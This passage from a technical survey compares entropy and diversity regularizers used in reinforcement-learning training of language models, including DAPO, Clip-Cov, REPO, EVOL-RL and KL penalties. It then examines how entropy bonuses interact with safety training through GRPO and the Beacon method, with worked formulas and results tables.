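Here p₊ and p₋ are the chances of a correct and a wrong response. Suppose a model solves the handshake problem half the time, using two correct methods equally often, and otherwise makes one of two mistakes equally often. The entropy is 0.69 + 0.35 + 0.35, or 1.39. Now suppose training removes one correct method and increases the number of equally common mistakes to four, while the model still solves the problem half the time. The entropy is 0.69 + 0 + 0.69, which is still 1.39, even though the model has lost half its correct methods.

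In the paper's experiments, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models. A bonus applied everywhere may therefore preserve errors as well as alternatives.

Gai and colleagues found that the effect of a bonus depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. On Countdown, where problems averaged 15.7 solutions, the bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4%. It lowered pass@8 by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7 solutions, and by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5. They explain that extra variety makes up for lost accuracy only when a problem has many solutions.

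### Asymmetric clipping

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets rare tokens gain more probability. This adds almost no computation, but it has no target level of entropy. When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with DAPO, entropy rose by 298% on AppWorld and 519% on AIME problems.

ADAPO adjusts the upper limit during training. It raises the limit by 5% when entropy is below its starting level and lowers it by 5% when entropy is above that level, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model completed an average of 78% after ADAPO, 73% after DAPO and 67% after GRPO. ADAPO only partly controlled entropy, which still doubled during training.

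### Methods that single out certain tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced, limit the updates that reduce entropy most. Both give each token a score based on its contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage:

score = (ln π − average ln π) × (A − average A)

Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.5 and the average advantage is 0. In a correct rollout with advantage +1.73, a token with probability 0.99 scores +0.85. A token with probability 0.05 in the same rollout scores −4.32, because making it more likely would spread probability more evenly. If the rare token appears in a wrong rollout with advantage −0.58, it scores +1.45. High scores can therefore come from making rare tokens less likely as well as from making common ones more likely.

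*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the formulas for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Clip-Cov randomly picks a small share of the high-scoring tokens and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but applies a KL penalty to them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, reports that Clip-Cov worked in an agent run after earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. With Clip-Cov applied to 2 in every 10,000 tokens, entropy stabilized, falling slowly from 0.73 to 0.64. But Clip-Cov isn't always stable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark within 400 steps. Its responses grew to the length limit and almost never included a final answer. Once nearly every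 rollout failed, rewards barely varied, so the model had little to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely took effect.

REPO, the other method from Petrenko and colleagues, changes the advantage of every token:

new advantage = A − β(ln π − average ln π)

The tested version of REPO makes β proportional to the size of the advantage and, for simplicity, drops the average. At the strongest setting, the advantage of a token with a probability of 0.05 rises from 1.73 to 1.99 in a correct rollout, and its penalty in a wrong rollout shrinks from −0.58 to −0.49. The advantage of a token with a probability of 0.99 hardly changes. REPO uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, so it takes no extra memory.

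The 32-billion-parameter model completed 73% of the AppWorld tasks after training with REPO and 71% with an adaptive entropy bonus. On AIME 2024, it scored 49% after REPO and 46% after ADAPO, both below its 51% after GRPO. With RLOO, the single-update method, it scored 77% on AppWorld and 53% on AIME 2024 without an entropy regularizer. Avoiding reused rollouts was therefore about as effective as the best regularizer, but it is slower on large computing systems because generating rollouts and updating the model can't overlap.

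Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse, so their method, *positive-advantage reweighting*, multiplies the training loss of those tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. An adaptive version lowers the weight by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 and raises it by 0.05 otherwise.

### The token methods compared

Jin and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. All the regularized runs used four updates per batch. The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, and all scores are percentages.

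| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@64 | Instruction following, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.8 |
| DAPO | 0.479 | 44.0 | 73.2 | 65.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
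| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| Randomly dropping some positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

Every regularizer had a higher pass@64 in mathematics than GRPO with four updates per batch, and Clip-Cov achieved this without lowering pass@1. But only Clip-Cov clearly beat GRPO with a single update. Dropping positive-advantage tokens at random gave about the same pass@1 as Clip-Cov but a lower pass@64, so choosing the tokens by covariance seems to matter mainly for coverage.

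The last column shows a possible drawback outside mathematics. The starting model scored 80.5% on this task, which wasn't part of the training, and every training method reduced coverage of it. The regularized models lost slightly more than the GRPO model did. Preserving entropy on mathematics problems therefore didn't preserve the range of good responses to other prompts, which is a reason for caution about safety.

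### Staying close to a reference policy

A stronger KL penalty should preserve more of the starting model's variety and reduce gains in reward, but experimental results are mixed. A small penalty lowered pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' experiments and only briefly delayed collapse in He and colleagues' experiments, while the strongest penalty weakened SIRL's defenses.

The direction of the KL penalty also affects diversity. The usual direction, KL(q ‖ π_ref), penalizes the new policy q for producing responses that the reference policy π_ref rarely gives, but penalizes it only slightly for dropping some of π_ref's responses. The reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ q), becomes infinite if q never produces a response that π_ref can give, so researchers call it *mass-covering*.

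Huang and colleagues derive the best policy under the mass-covering penalty:

q(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the effect of both penalties on the earlier sleeping-tablet question, where the rewards were 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90.

| Response | Reference | Usual KL, β = 0.02 | Usual KL, β = 0.033 | Mass-covering KL, β = 0.02 |
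|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the label's limit | 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Asks why | 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.116 | 0.098 |
| Refuses | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.036 |

The last two columns give the top response the same probability, but the mass-covering penalty leaves the refusal twice as likely as in the other column. This penalty protects the least favored response most. The calculation assumes an ideal update. Real training could still lose rare responses because they don't appear among the rollouts.

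Either penalty keeps the model close to its old mistakes as well as its old variety. Huang and colleagues therefore propose *conditional KL*, which limits only changes in how the model divides probability among the correct responses. In principle, the model can then become correct more often without giving up correct alternatives. But this requires knowing which responses are correct, and a majority vote can get that wrong.

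### Extra reward for rare correct solutions

Other methods change the reward for a whole response. FlowRL, the diversity method in the moral-dilemma experiments, does this by matching probabilities to rewards. Differential smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, treats correct and wrong responses differently:

- **Correct response:** new advantage = A − γ₁ ln π(y)
- **Wrong response:** new advantage = A + γ₂ ln π(y)

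π(y) is the probability of the whole response. On Countdown, γ₁ was 0.03 and γ₂ was 0.01. If two correct solutions have log-probabilities of −20 and −40, their advantages rise by 0.6 and 1.2, so the rarer one gains more. A wrong response with a log-probability of −40 loses 0.4. The idea is to spread probability among correct solutions while concentrating it elsewhere, since variety among wrong answers has no value in these tasks. The formula doesn't correct for length, though, so a correct response can also earn a larger bonus by being longer.

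Differential smoothing adds little computation because training already calculates the probabilities it uses. Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. It needed only 16 attempts to match GRPO's pass@64.

The researchers also tested an "unlikeliness reward", which ranks the solutions in a group by probability and favors the less likely ones. It did well on some tasks but not in mathematics. Another method, which rewarded pass@k directly, slightly raised pass@64 but lowered pass@1, and training collapsed on Countdown. Differential smoothing was more reliable than either, but all these comparisons used answer keys.

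### EVOL-RL's reward bands

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for *semantic novelty*, or how much a response's reasoning differs from that of other rollouts. A separate model turns each reasoning trace into an embedding. The novelty score is

u = 1 − ½(s + m)

where s is the trace's average similarity to others in its group (majority or minority) and m is its highest similarity to any other rollout. The program then rescales the scores within each group so that the least novel response gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. With ũ as the rescaled score, the reward is:

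- **Matches the majority answer:** 0.5 + 0.5ũ, from 0.5 to 1
- **Gives another answer:** −1 + 0.5ũ, from −1 to −0.5
- **Gives no numeric final answer:** −1

The bands don't overlap, so the least novel majority response still earns more than the most novel minority response.

In the handshake example, rollouts A, B and D answered 30, and rollout C gave the correct answer, 15. Suppose A and B use nearly the same reasoning, with a similarity of 0.95, while D reaches 30 in a different way. The other similarities, also invented, are 0.60 for A and D, 0.65 for B and D, 0.55 for A and C, 0.60 for B and C, and 0.70 for C and D.

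| Rollout | Answer | s | m | u | ũ | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.775 | 0.95 | 0.138 | 0.06 | 0.53 | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| B | 30 | 0.800 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.32 | +0.58 |
| D | 30 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.338 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.99 | +0.58 |
| C | 15 | – | 0.70 | – | 0 | −1.00 | −1.67 | −1.73 |

The novelty reward strengthens D's unusual route to 30 and weakens the near-duplicates, but it does almost nothing for C. C is the only member of the minority group, so its novelty can't be compared with another member's, and it gets the same reward as a response with no answer.

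EVOL-RL also includes two of the token methods, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.003 and DAPO's upper clipping limit of 0.28.

### Results and ablations

Zhou and colleagues compared EVOL-RL with TTRL, the plain majority-vote method, using two Qwen3 models, three training sets and five benchmarks. On average, EVOL-RL scored 5.3 points higher on pass@1 and 11.8 points higher on pass@16. On AIME 2024, EVOL-RL reached a pass@16 of 43.2%, compared with 32.4% for the starting model, while three other self-rewarded methods scored below the starting model.

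They then removed its parts. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2025, which was in neither training set. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.5 / 30.0 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| TTRL | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| Without novelty | 11.1 / 34.8 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
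| Without the entropy bonus | 14.7 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 11.4 / 31.3 | 8.1 / 31.1 |
| Without the entropy bonus or higher limit | 12.5 / 37.4 | 9.2 / 32.2 |

In training on AIME 2024, the token methods produced most of the gain in pass@16. Without novelty, pass@16 was 37.4%, about 19 points above TTRL, and novelty added fewer than 5 points. In training on MATH-500, novelty contributed 7 points of the 12-point gain.

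Removing the entropy bonus in training on AIME 2024 lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 17.1% to 6.6% and pass@16 from 42.0% to 27.8%, a surprisingly large drop. Across all five benchmarks, the model scored within about 2 points of the starting model, so it seems to have learned almost nothing rather than collapsed. Removing the higher clipping limit as well gave better results than removing the bonus alone, so the parts interact and don't each contribute a fixed share of the gain.

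The weight on novelty also matters. When the researchers doubled it, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 43.2% to 35.7%. When they quadrupled it, the bands overlapped, which let novelty outrank the vote, and pass@1 on MATH-500 fell from 79.8% to 36.4%.

EVOL-RL uses extra compute to generate longer responses, as well as to calculate embeddings. Between steps 40 and 105 of one run, its average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens, while TTRL's shrank from 524 to 488. Longer reasoning may explain part of the accuracy gain.

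The same additions also improved training with true answers, raising pass@16 over ordinary GRPO by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025. Much of the benefit therefore isn't specific to self-rewarding, and the result doesn't show that EVOL-RL removes the extra risk from wrong votes.

### Why novelty can't repair a wrong majority

A proof by Zhou and colleagues helps to explain the limits of novelty. They analyze a simplified objective in which the program knows which responses are correct:

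J = average reward + λ × average difference between two responses

If λ is positive but small enough, every best policy gives only correct responses and uses every correct line of reasoning. Without the difference term, a policy that uses just one correct line of reasoning is as good as one that uses them all.

Now suppose the reward instead comes from a majority vote, and the majority is wrong. The same proof applies, with "matches the majority" in place of "correct". The best policy uses every line of reasoning that leads to the wrong answer and never gives the right one. Novelty preserves variety among the responses that the vote selects, whether or not the vote was right.

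EVOL-RL softens the penalty for novel minority responses, which may slow their disappearance. It can give such a response a slightly positive advantage, but only if the votes are very scattered. For this to happen when average rewards are near the middle of each reward band, the leading answer must have less than about a sixth of the rollouts. Once a wrong answer has a large lead, training makes a correct minority response less likely.

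Correction therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as improvement on other problems that changes a later vote. EVOL-RL keeps this possible. When the majority was wrong, the share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 45.3% to 55.5% between steps 40 and 105, but had fallen to 50.9% by step 180. The researchers say EVOL-RL doesn't guarantee that a wrong majority will be overturned.

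Other regularizers could increase the harm from a wrong majority vote. Differential smoothing penalizes rare "wrong" responses more than common ones. If a majority vote determined which responses were wrong, a rare correct answer would receive the largest penalty. REPO instead reduces penalties on rare tokens, so it might combine better with majority votes. However, Petrenko and colleagues tested it only with external rewards.

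### Wording or distinct reasoning?

Token-level methods preserve uncertainty about the next word, which may not lead to a different argument. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested this by grouping valid solutions by approach and calculating the effective number of approaches, exp(H), where H is the entropy over the groups. Two equally common approaches give an effective number of 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.38. *Retention* is the effective number after training divided by the effective number before.

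For the 7-billion-parameter model, retention was 89.6% after GRPO, 88.8% after DAPO, 92.3% after KL-Cov and 93.5% after Clip-Cov, measured before Clip-Cov's collapse. The four methods ranked in the same order for a 3-billion-parameter model. DAPO retained slightly fewer approaches than GRPO at both sizes, although its clipping rule is meant to promote variety. EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to the model's uncertainty, retained the most at both sizes, with 96.2% and 99.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

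EVOL-RL's novelty score is meant to measure reasoning more directly, but it depends on embeddings. To test the embeddings, Zhou and colleagues had another model reword 300 solutions without changing the steps. The average similarity between a solution and its reworded copy was 0.83, compared with 0.68 between different solutions to the same problem. They conclude that the score reflects reasoning rather than wording. But a reworded copy was still about half as far from the original as a separate solution was, and because scores are rescaled within a small group, a slight difference can receive the full novelty reward. Lee and colleagues' finding that rewording can distort embedding distance remains a concern.

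More direct evidence comes from pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. A judge model found different approaches in 11.1% of pairs from the starting model and 22.2% of pairs after EVOL-RL training. The result is encouraging but weak, because there were only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

| Method | What it directly preserves | Evidence on coverage or approaches | Rewards in the tests |
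|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Uncertainty about the next token | Coverage rose or fell, depending on the task | External; majority votes within EVOL-RL |
| Asymmetric clipping | Room for rare tokens to gain probability | DAPO retained slightly fewer approaches than GRPO | External; majority votes within EVOL-RL |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Uncertainty at selected tokens | Retained slightly more approaches than GRPO | External |
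| REPO and ADAPO | Token entropy near its starting level | Better task success, but not in all mathematics tests | External |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | Token entropy near a target | Higher pass@64 than GRPO with four updates | External |
| KL penalty | Similarity to an earlier policy | Mixed effects on coverage | External, majority votes and confidence |
| Differential smoothing | Rare correct responses | Higher pass@k | External |
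| EVOL-RL's novelty reward | Differences in embedded reasoning | More pairs of correct solutions with different approaches | Majority votes and external |

### Safety cases with no final answer

EVOL-RL would need changes before a model could learn anything from the bare question about sleeping tablets. It gives every response without a numeric final answer a reward of −1, so a group of such responses would have no differences in reward. Someone would first have to sort the responses by verdict, as with a plain majority vote. The novelty score would also need to compare the reasons for a verdict, because a score based on embeddings may count two differently worded apologies as different reasoning.

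Token methods don't require a final answer, but they would need a criterion for which uncertainty to keep. A developer may want varied reasoning about the question on its own but a consistent refusal when the user plans to drug a flatmate. A single entropy target would not allow both, so the developer would have to set different targets for clear and borderline requests, then check whether the extra entropy produced different reasons or just different phrasing.

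A KL penalty would need a reference policy that already handles borderline requests well. If the reference almost always refuses the tablet question, even a mass-covering penalty will mostly preserve refusals. Differential smoothing and conditional KL would need a judge that decides which responses are acceptable and accepts more than one verdict where several are reasonable.

EVOL-RL also has a problem with cases where informed people defend different verdicts. Suppose five of eight rollouts give a specific limit to the user who already takes too many tablets, and three refuse. The reward bands would preserve different reasons for giving the limit but make refusals less likely. To keep both verdicts, the reward would have to put every defensible verdict in the upper band, and a person or outside judge would have to decide which verdicts are defensible.

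## When an entropy bonus spreads unsafe answers

An entropy bonus can preserve mistakes as well as useful variety. If a model always answers a certain request harmfully, the bonus may only give it more ways to do so. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a remedy called Beacon. The paper used external rewards, but it is relevant to the third link, from narrower outputs to worse safety judgments, because GRPO can't correct a model whose rollouts all fail in the same way.

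### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO can learn that one response is safer than another only if both appear in the same group. If a model responds safely to a prompt with probability p, the chance that G independent rollouts include both safe and unsafe responses is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the rollouts are safe and that all are unsafe. When p, the chance that a rollout is safe, is 0.02, a group of eight is entirely unsafe 85% of the time and mixed about 15% of the time. When p is 0.5, the group is mixed 99% of the time.

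When every rollout for a request earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, which Chen and colleagues call *advantage collapse*. This does little harm if all the responses are safe, but if they are all unsafe, the model learns nothing from GRPO about a request it handles badly.

Collapse slows learning on such a request but doesn't always stop it. If only one of eight rollouts is safe, it gets an advantage of +2.65, which can produce a large update. Using 64 rollouts instead of eight would raise the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 73%, but would require eight times as much sampling.

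In initial experiments with harmful prompts and binary rewards, Chen and colleagues found that half of the eight-rollout groups were entirely unsafe. Tied rewards are also common in mathematics. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found them in 28% to 45% of groups, depending on the model, in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Their remedy adds invented rewards when calculating a group's average. In an all-wrong group, small positive values raise the average above zero, so every real rollout gets a negative advantage. Doing this only for all-wrong groups raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 63.2%.

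Chen and colleagues tested three other remedies for collapse on Qwen3-8B, and none improved safety. With these remedies, safety error ranged from 16.1% to 16.5%, compared with 15.5% for plain GRPO. Safety error is the average of the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts. The researchers conclude that a model also needs to learn what a safe response looks like. If nearly all of its likely responses are unsafe, making eight of them less likely may mostly make other unsafe ones more likely. The result could also mean that collapse wasn't the main thing limiting GRPO.

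### What remains when the advantages vanish

With all advantages at zero, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still affect how the model responds to that prompt. For a policy q, the objective becomes

J(q) = −λ_K KL(q ‖ π_ref) + λ_H H(q)

where λ_K and λ_H are the weights of the two terms. Chen and colleagues consider a prompt for which every response within the model's reach is unsafe. Expanding the terms gives

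J(q) = λ_K Σ q(y) ln π_ref(y) − (λ_K + λ_H) Σ q(y) ln q(y)

Now define a flattened version of the reference policy:

q*(y) = π_ref(y)^α / Z, with α = λ_K / (λ_K + λ_H)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q* into the objective leaves

J(q) = (λ_K + λ_H) (ln Z − KL(q ‖ q*))

As in Dymetman's proof, this is highest when q equals q*. If both weights are positive, α lies between 0 and 1, and raising probabilities to the power α brings them closer together.

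With equal weights, α is ½, so the best policy's probabilities are the square roots of the reference probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose three unsafe responses have reference probabilities of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. Their square roots are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.17, which add up to 1.47.

| Unsafe response | Reference, or KL penalty alone | Equal weights | Entropy bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
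| Second | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

The model's answers become more varied, but all of them are still unsafe. Chen and colleagues call this *unsafe diversification*.

The result depends on the model having no safe response to sample. Suppose it also has one safe response with a probability of 0.02, and the most common unsafe one has 0.79 instead of 0.81. The same formula raises the safe response's probability to 0.09, which increases the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 52%. An entropy bonus could therefore help GRPO find rare safe responses.

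However, many of the vast number of responses a real model can write are nonsense. *TRE* (2026) argues that entropy bonuses move probability to the many tokens that make no sense in context. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows that a bonus can push a policy to a uniform distribution. A strong bonus might therefore lead the model to write gibberish before it writes many safe answers.

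### Did the entropy bonus cause it?

Chen and colleagues found that during GRPO training, the model kept giving unsafe responses to difficult harmful prompts while the semantic entropy of those responses rose. They plot the increase but don't state its size. The pattern fits their theory, but they didn't run the same training without the entropy bonus. Updates from other prompts could also have made the unsafe responses more varied.

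They also gave the bonus an unusually large weight of 1.0, the same as the KL penalty. In mathematics training, *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a weight of 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40, while 0.001 did not. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that accuracy dropped suddenly at 0.1. The right weight also depends on the data. In *Magistral* (2025), with the same weight, entropy fell during training on mathematics but rose too far when the data also included code. Training programs may scale these terms differently, so the weights aren't strictly comparable.

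In the theory, the best policy depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Weights of 0.001 each would give the same flattened distribution as weights of 1.0, but the pull towards it would be a thousand times weaker. Rewards on other prompts could easily outweigh that pull, so unsafe diversification may be much weaker with more typical training settings.

### How Beacon works

Beacon keeps the entropy bonus and adds four things to GRPO. The first is a filter that sorts a group's eight rollouts by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then drops the pair with the smallest gap. Keeping three of the four pairs worked best, and keeping only one generally made results worse.

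The filter can't help when all the rollouts tie, so Beacon also trains the model on a safe reference response to each harmful prompt. It adds the average log-probability of the reference's tokens, including those in its reasoning, to the objective. The references come from ThinkSafe's data, which the model wrote when instructed to refuse.

The third part is a separate reward for each kind of prompt. An outside reward model scores every response for safety, utility and honesty. On a harmful prompt, only the safety score counts. On a harmless prompt, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. For example, a refusal of a harmless request might score 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, while a useful answer scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Safety alone would favor the refusal, but under Beacon the refusal gets a reward of 0.6 and the useful answer gets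 0.9. *SAVeR²* (2026) also gives harmless prompts their own rewards, including one for reasoning that recognizes the request as harmless.

Finally, Beacon adds a second KL penalty, on harmless prompts only, which keeps the model's answers to them close to those it gave before safety training. López-Ávila and colleagues used a similar penalty in their work on political requests. Beacon's ordinary KL penalty still applies to every prompt, so it also limits how much the model changes on harmful ones.

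### Results beside plain GRPO

Each cell in the table gives three percentages: harmful responses averaged over three benchmarks, harmless XSTest prompts refused, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before safety training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 0.8 / 74.5 | 33.0 / 0.8 / 75.7 | 1.9 / 1.2 / 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 0.4 / 76.1 | 20.0 / 2.0 / 78.1 | 2.1 / 1.2 / 80.6 |
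| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 1.2 / 69.2 | 30.8 / 6.4 / 67.5 | 21.5 / 0.4 / 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 0.4 / 67.7 | 13.0 / 25.6 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 0.4 / 67.9 |

Beacon had fewer harmful responses and better reasoning scores than GRPO on all four models. GRPO made Qwen3-4B less safe on average because harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 32.0% on one benchmark, although they fell on the other two. Beacon's advantage in over-refusal is clearest on the larger DeepSeek model. The differences on the Qwen models are tiny, since 1.2% is only three of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

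The classifier Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the reference responses and judged the results, which could have favored Beacon. But GPT-6 and human raters reached similar conclusions on Qwen3-8B. Safety error was 2.1% for Beacon and 16.5% for GRPO according to GPT-6, and 1.9% and 16.8% according to the human raters.

Chen and colleagues also tested versions of Beacon with some parts removed on Qwen3-8B. "Safe rollouts" is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

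| Version | Safety error | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.16 | 10.2 | 78.3 | 24.3 |
| Filter and safe references | 2.36 | 14.4 | 78.9 | 49.7 |
| Beacon without the filter | 5.42 | 1.4 | 79.2 | 50.5 |
| Beacon without safe references | 4.68 | 1.6 | 79.5 | 50.4 |
| Beacon without separate rewards | 2.04 | 7.8 | 80.0 | 50.3 |
| Beacon without the harmless-prompt KL penalty | 2.25 | 6.6 | 79.9 | 50.3 |
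| Full Beacon | 1.88 | 1.2 | 80.6 | 50.6 |

The results are clearest for over-refusal. Adding safe references to the filter raised it from 10.2% to 14.4%. Adding either the separate rewards or the KL penalty on harmless prompts then cut it by about half, and adding both reduced it to 1.2%.

The safety results are harder to interpret. The filter alone lowered the error to 5.16%, from 15.5% for plain GRPO, although it gives the model nothing to learn from when all rollouts tie. This suggests that much of the gain came from something other than repairing collapsed groups. The safety column also can't be the same four-benchmark average throughout, because an over-refusal rate of 14.4% alone would make that average at least 3.6%.

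The share of safe rollouts was just as high without the safe references when the other three parts were present, although Chen and colleagues credit the references with doubling it. Even with full Beacon, only about half of the rollouts were safe, while just 2.1% of benchmark responses were harmful. The training prompts may have been harder than the benchmark's, or the rollout figure may be an average over all of training.

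The share of all-unsafe groups and the semantic entropy of unsafe responses generally fell as the researchers added each of Beacon's parts to GRPO, and both were lowest with full Beacon. Less variety was an improvement here because the entropy measure covered only unsafe responses.

### Different reasons, different outcomes

An entropy bonus encourages a model to vary both the reasoning behind its safe final responses and the harmful help it gives.

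Training can separate the reasoning from the answer by rewarding them differently, as Kim and Kumar did with SEAR in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. On harmful prompts, SEAR rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas, up to a limit, and the final answer for being safe. When the researchers instead applied the combined reward to the whole rollout, harmful reasoning kept increasing and spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Rewarding each part separately kept the exploration under control.

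SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. The score was 0.892 for a model whose reward on harmful prompts depended only on the answer's safety. This is evidence that exploring risky ideas can help with borderline requests. However, the researchers measured how harmful the reasoning was, not how many different reasons it contained, and both models learned from outside judges.

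*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that variety can help. The researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model either light or heavy supervised training before GRPO. The lightly trained version wrote more varied responses and reached a better balance between safety and over-refusal. The researchers credit the variety, which they say helped the model explore useful answers to harmless prompts. But the two versions also differed in how much they had learned from the supervised examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

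When a model produces varied answers, the reward still has to favor the useful ones. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the model gave much shorter responses and refused even harmless requests. Adding ambiguous prompts with a reward for helpfulness reduced refusals without making the model less safe. In tasks with checkable answers, *G²RPO* encourages variety only among good outcomes by giving extra reward to correct approaches that the model rarely uses.

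### Borderline requests and self-rewards

Chen and colleagues hardly tested borderline judgment. In their theory, every response is either safe or unsafe, and Beacon needs someone to label every prompt as harmful or harmless before training. As with AlphaAlign, the bare tablet question fits neither label well. If a developer labeled it harmful, the model would learn from a reference refusal.

XSTest came closest to testing borderline cases. The four models in the main comparison refused at most 1.2% of its harmless prompts before safety training, so the test could show whether Beacon caused new over-refusal but not whether it improved judgment.

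Self-rewards could make the problem with unsafe groups worse. All-unsafe groups would still give no signal, and if only one of a group's eight rollouts were safe, a majority vote over verdicts would penalize it. Training on the few groups that could have made the model safer would then make safe responses even rarer. An entropy bonus might slow that decline, but it would also preserve a variety of unsafe responses.
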